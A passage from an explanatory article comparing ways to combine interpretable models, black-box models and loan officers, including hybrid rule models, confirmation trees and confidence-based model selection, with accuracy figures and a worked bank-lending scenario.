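The designer sets the two weights. A large α₁ keeps the rules short, and a large α₂ makes them cover more cases. At each step, the algorithm tries to shorten the rules, cover more cases or correct a mistake. If the black box made the mistake, the algorithm has to add a rule that covers the case, since it cannot change the black box. The algorithm needs only the black box's predictions and the true outcomes, so a bank could build a hybrid around a model that a supplier keeps secret. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) warns that finding a good readable model is often computationally very hard, and that fitting a hybrid can only be harder.

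Wang and Lin also built a version with a linear formula and two cut-offs. At the bank, the formula might predict repayment for applicants who score 2 or more and default for those who score 0 or less, while the black box would decide for those who score 1.

Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, extended this to more than two answers. Each possible answer gets its own linear formula. If one formula's score exceeds all the others by a set margin, the system gives that formula's answer, and otherwise it gives the black box's. In training, the formula for the right answer has to win by the full margin on cases the black box gets wrong, while on cases it gets right, it is enough that no formula for a wrong answer wins by that margin.

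The table shows the examples that the two papers describe in detail.

| Problem and readable part | Cases the readable part decided | Hybrid's accuracy | Black box's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data, rules | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Income from census data, linear formula | 39.0% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
| Offences by children, rules | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Offences by children, linear formula | 85.5% | 90.6% | 90.3% |
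| Illnesses of young children in India, competing formulas | 77.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% |

In four of these examples, a readable model decided most of the cases with almost no loss of accuracy. The small gains over the black box mean little. The test set for children's offences had about 800 children, so a difference of 0.2 points amounts to one or two children, and Wang and Lin apparently picked their examples from many hybrids whose test results they had plotted. For the illness data, Rafique and colleagues had equalized the number of children with each illness, so the figures don't show how accurate the models would be for an ordinary group of children.

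Other problems had no such easy region. When Wang and Lin predicted whether drivers would accept a coupon and whether police would frisk someone they had stopped, accuracy fell steadily as the readable part handled more cases. For the coupons, the best black box was 77.4% accurate and the best readable model 67.8%. Accuracy also fell on the other three datasets that Rafique and colleagues tried.

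Even the census result looks less impressive given that an ordinary decision tree with fewer than 30 end points also reached 85.0% and decided every case. The hybrid's advantage was that its readable part had only two rules. Both rules predict a low income, so nobody the system expects to earn more than $50,000 gets a readable reason. If a bank's hybrid similarly had rules that only approved people, every refusal would come from the black box, leaving the applicants most likely to ask for a reason without a readable one.

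A hybrid also doesn't show the officer when the models conflict, so if the rules decide the plumber's case, she never learns that the black box disagreed. The hybrid's accuracy can differ from the black box's only because of these conflicts. On the census data, the hybrid got roughly 60 more people wrong than the black box, out of about 9,800, so the rules were wrong in about 60 more of these conflicts than they were right. Wang and Lin designed the hybrid to provide readable reasons with little loss of accuracy, not to find the black box's mistakes. But a bank could set α₂ to zero, so that a rule would be included only if it corrected more of the black box's errors than it introduced. That search might well find the rule about self-employed applicants.

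### Improving the scoring rule in advance

Gadzinski and Castello used neural networks to improve a short decision tree. They first had an algorithm build a tree of five questions from 4,445 loans. The first question is whether the applicant has been in the same job for more than five years. If so, the tree approves the loan at once. The other questions are about earlier defaults, savings, home ownership and whether the job is permanent.

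They then plotted how the predictions of ten neural networks changed with each variable and each pair. Among people with five years in their job, those with no earlier default were about half as likely to default as those who had one. A permanent job made little difference unless the applicant also had savings. These plots led to two changes:

1. A simple algorithm reordered the questions by their importance in the plots, which moved the one about a permanent job to the end.
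2. The researchers chose two extra branches. Applicants with five to ten years in their job now also need a clean record, and applicants who reach the last question with a permanent job also need some savings.

The tree's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 76.6%. The paper calls the improvement significant, although the reported p-value is 5.3%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold. A logistic regression using all 13 available variables was the most accurate model, at 79.1%, slightly ahead of the neural networks.

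All four points came from the first change. The branches people chose left overall accuracy at 76.6% but changed the kinds of mistakes the tree made. The original tree caught 63.5% of the borrowers who later defaulted. The reordered tree caught 36.4%, and the extra branches raised that to 41.9%. So the new trees are more accurate mainly because they approve more people, in a dataset where approving everyone would be right 71% of the time.

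That may not suit a lender. Out of 1,000 applicants, the final tree approves about 100 more good borrowers than the original tree, and about 63 more who will default. If a default costs more than about 1.6 times what a good loan earns, the lender would make more money with the original tree, even though it is less accurate. The same applies when the models disagree. Counting correct answers treats a wrongful refusal and a bad loan as equally serious, so a lender that considers one worse should weight them accordingly before it chooses a rule.

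### Choosing which model to show

A bank could also decide which model's advice the officer sees in each case. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) propose this in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* because people tend to distrust an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. An AI that specialises in correcting a person's weak spots may often contradict her elsewhere, and she may then ignore it when she needs it.

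Their system contains two models. They train one to agree with the person when she is confident, and the other to be right when she is not. For each new case, the system shows her the prediction of whichever model is more confident. She doesn't have to report her own confidence, because the models' confidence roughly indicates whether she is confident about that case.

They tested the system on 4,054 photographs of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. The simulated team of person and AI was right 75.1% of the time, compared with 69.1% with a standard model and 70.9% with a single model trained to help the team as much as possible.

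However, the advice was tested on simulated people, using 4,644 human judgements of 500 photographs and a formula for trust. According to the formula, a person ignores advice whenever she is confident. When she is unsure, she follows the AI as often as it agrees with her confident judgements, so if it agrees with 90% of those, she follows it 90% of the time. The design and the test both assume that people respond to disagreement in this way.

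The results for the models alone are more useful to the bank, because the researchers did not have to simulate them. Alone, the two models were right on 61.7% and 61.0% of the photographs. Using the more confident model's answer for each photograph raised accuracy to 82.6%, so a rule that uses confidence can be far more accurate than either model. The gain was this large because the researchers had trained the models for different photographs, whereas the bank's two models are not specialised in this way.

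Following that rule without a person would also have been 7.5 points more accurate than the simulated team. An AI trained to agree with the officer when she is confident will tend to agree with her when she is confident but wrong. This doesn't reduce accuracy in the simulation, because the simulated officer ignores advice when she is confident, but a real officer might have reconsidered after a warning.

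### Letting a second person settle disagreements

The hybrid confirmation tree gives people no advice. A person and an AI judge the same case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. *Confirmation trees*, the original proposal, presents this as a way to keep decisions accountable, because a human expert always approves the final answer.

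If both people have accuracy *p*ₕ, the AI has accuracy *p*ₐ, and all of them make their errors independently, then Berger and colleagues give the tree's accuracy as:

$$A_{\text{tree}} = p_h p_a + p_h(1-p_a)p_h + (1-p_h)p_a p_h$$

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, only the first person is right and the tie-breaker supports her. In the third, only the AI is right and the tie-breaker supports it. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time:

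$$0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826$$

The tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than any of its members. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases. The AI is right in 63% of those disagreements, so a tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time does better than always siding with the AI. The tree is more accurate than this AI only if the people are right more than two thirds of the time. If they were right only 60% of the time, the tree's accuracy would be 74.4%, well below the AI's.

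Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Their ten datasets contain 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. Nobody in these studies had followed the tree, so the researchers simulated it by pairing people who had judged the same case without help. The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points in the pooled data.

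The tree did better because its tie-breakers chose a correct AI answer much more often than advised people gave up their own wrong answers. When the AI was right, the tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than advised people, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 points less often. If those differences held, the tree would do better overall whenever the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases. In these datasets, the AI was right in 77% of cases.

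In four of the datasets, some people had also seen explanations of the AI's advice. The tree did better than these groups in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from Lai and Tan's 2019 study of fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people only 51.1%, which is close to chance. A tie-breaker who is guessing rejects half of the AI's correct answers in the disagreements. By the formula, the tree would be right in about 70% of cases there, while people with the AI's help were right in 74.6%.

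The choice of tie-breaker also matters. Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy. Those in the lowest third did 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the top third, but about a point worse when the tie-breaker also came from the lowest third. An organisation could therefore reserve its most accurate people for the disagreements, which made up about a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the dataset.

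Two related papers compare the tree with procedures that use only people. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), the tree was up to 10 points more accurate than a human majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. *In search for complementarity* found it a strong alternative to a tree with only human judges, for people of every skill level, in data on deepfakes, reoffending and skin tumours. When a question has more than two possible answers, the tie-breaker may give an answer that matches neither of the first two, so people need another way to combine opinions. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of open-ended diagnosis in which mixed groups of people and AI models did best, because people and models make different mistakes.

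These comparisons do not show that the tree beats the AI alone. Where advised people were less accurate than the AI, the tree only narrowed the gap. In these disagreements, tie-breakers were on average about as accurate as a policy of always siding with the AI, which the agreement rates described earlier had implied.

### One officer and two models

The bank could replace the first person with the scoring rule. It would accept every prediction the two models share and ask the officer to judge the 150 conflicts without seeing either model's answer. This amounts to a majority vote among the officer and the two models. The bank would make the same decisions if the officer went first and the scoring rule settled her disagreements with the black box. But she would then have to judge all 1,000 applicants instead of 150, so it makes sense to run the models first.

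Either way, the bank loses the accountability of the original tree, where two people and one AI decide and at least one person always supports the final answer. With one person and two models, the models can outvote her, and when she judges only the conflicts, nobody looks at the decisions for 850 applicants. If the law or the bank's own policy requires a person to approve each loan, this version does not meet the requirement.

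A second officer would restore that approval but would take considerably more staff time. If each officer is right about 80% of applicants and the black box about 85%, the first officer and the black box would disagree on 290 of 1,000 loans if their errors were independent. The bank would then need 1,290 human judgements instead of 150. If the second officer's errors were independent too, the bank would be right in 91.2% of cases. But if the second officer supported the black box as often as the tie-breakers in the ten datasets supported the AI (71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% when it was wrong), accuracy would be only 85.7%, or seven more correct decisions per 1,000 than the black box makes alone.

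An officer who judges the conflicts blind also can't check the scoring rule's five lines. This may matter less than it seems to, because Berger and colleagues found no clear overall improvement in how well people told right advice from wrong when the AI explained itself. However, those were explanations of a single AI, and an officer with two models might still find a missed payment that the bank recorded by mistake.

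The greater loss from voting is the officer's private information. Her knowledge that the plumber has lost his largest customer counts no more than a vague feeling about him would. If a second officer breaks the tie without hearing about the customer, the fact may have no effect. The first officer could add such facts to the file but leave out her opinion, so that the second officer has the same information but doesn't simply copy her judgement.

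A bank with one officer could instead follow its best fixed rule by default and let her overrule it only when she can state a relevant fact that neither model's inputs include. Take the rule that gets 120 of the 150 conflicts right, and say she knows such a fact in 20 of the 150. In those 20, the rule would be right 10 times and she would be right 16 times, so letting her decide them raises the total to 126. If she also overrules the rule on a hunch in another 30 conflicts and is right in only 10 of them, the total falls to 116, which is more than the black box's 100 but less than the 120 the rule gets without her.

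She still has to read all 150 files to find the 20 facts, so this saves no time over free choice. She may also learn to present a hunch as a fact. But once the loans have been repaid or have defaulted, the bank could use her written reasons to check which kinds of facts were associated with the rule's mistakes. If losing a major customer was one of them, the bank could start asking every self-employed applicant about it and add a sixth line to the scoring rule.
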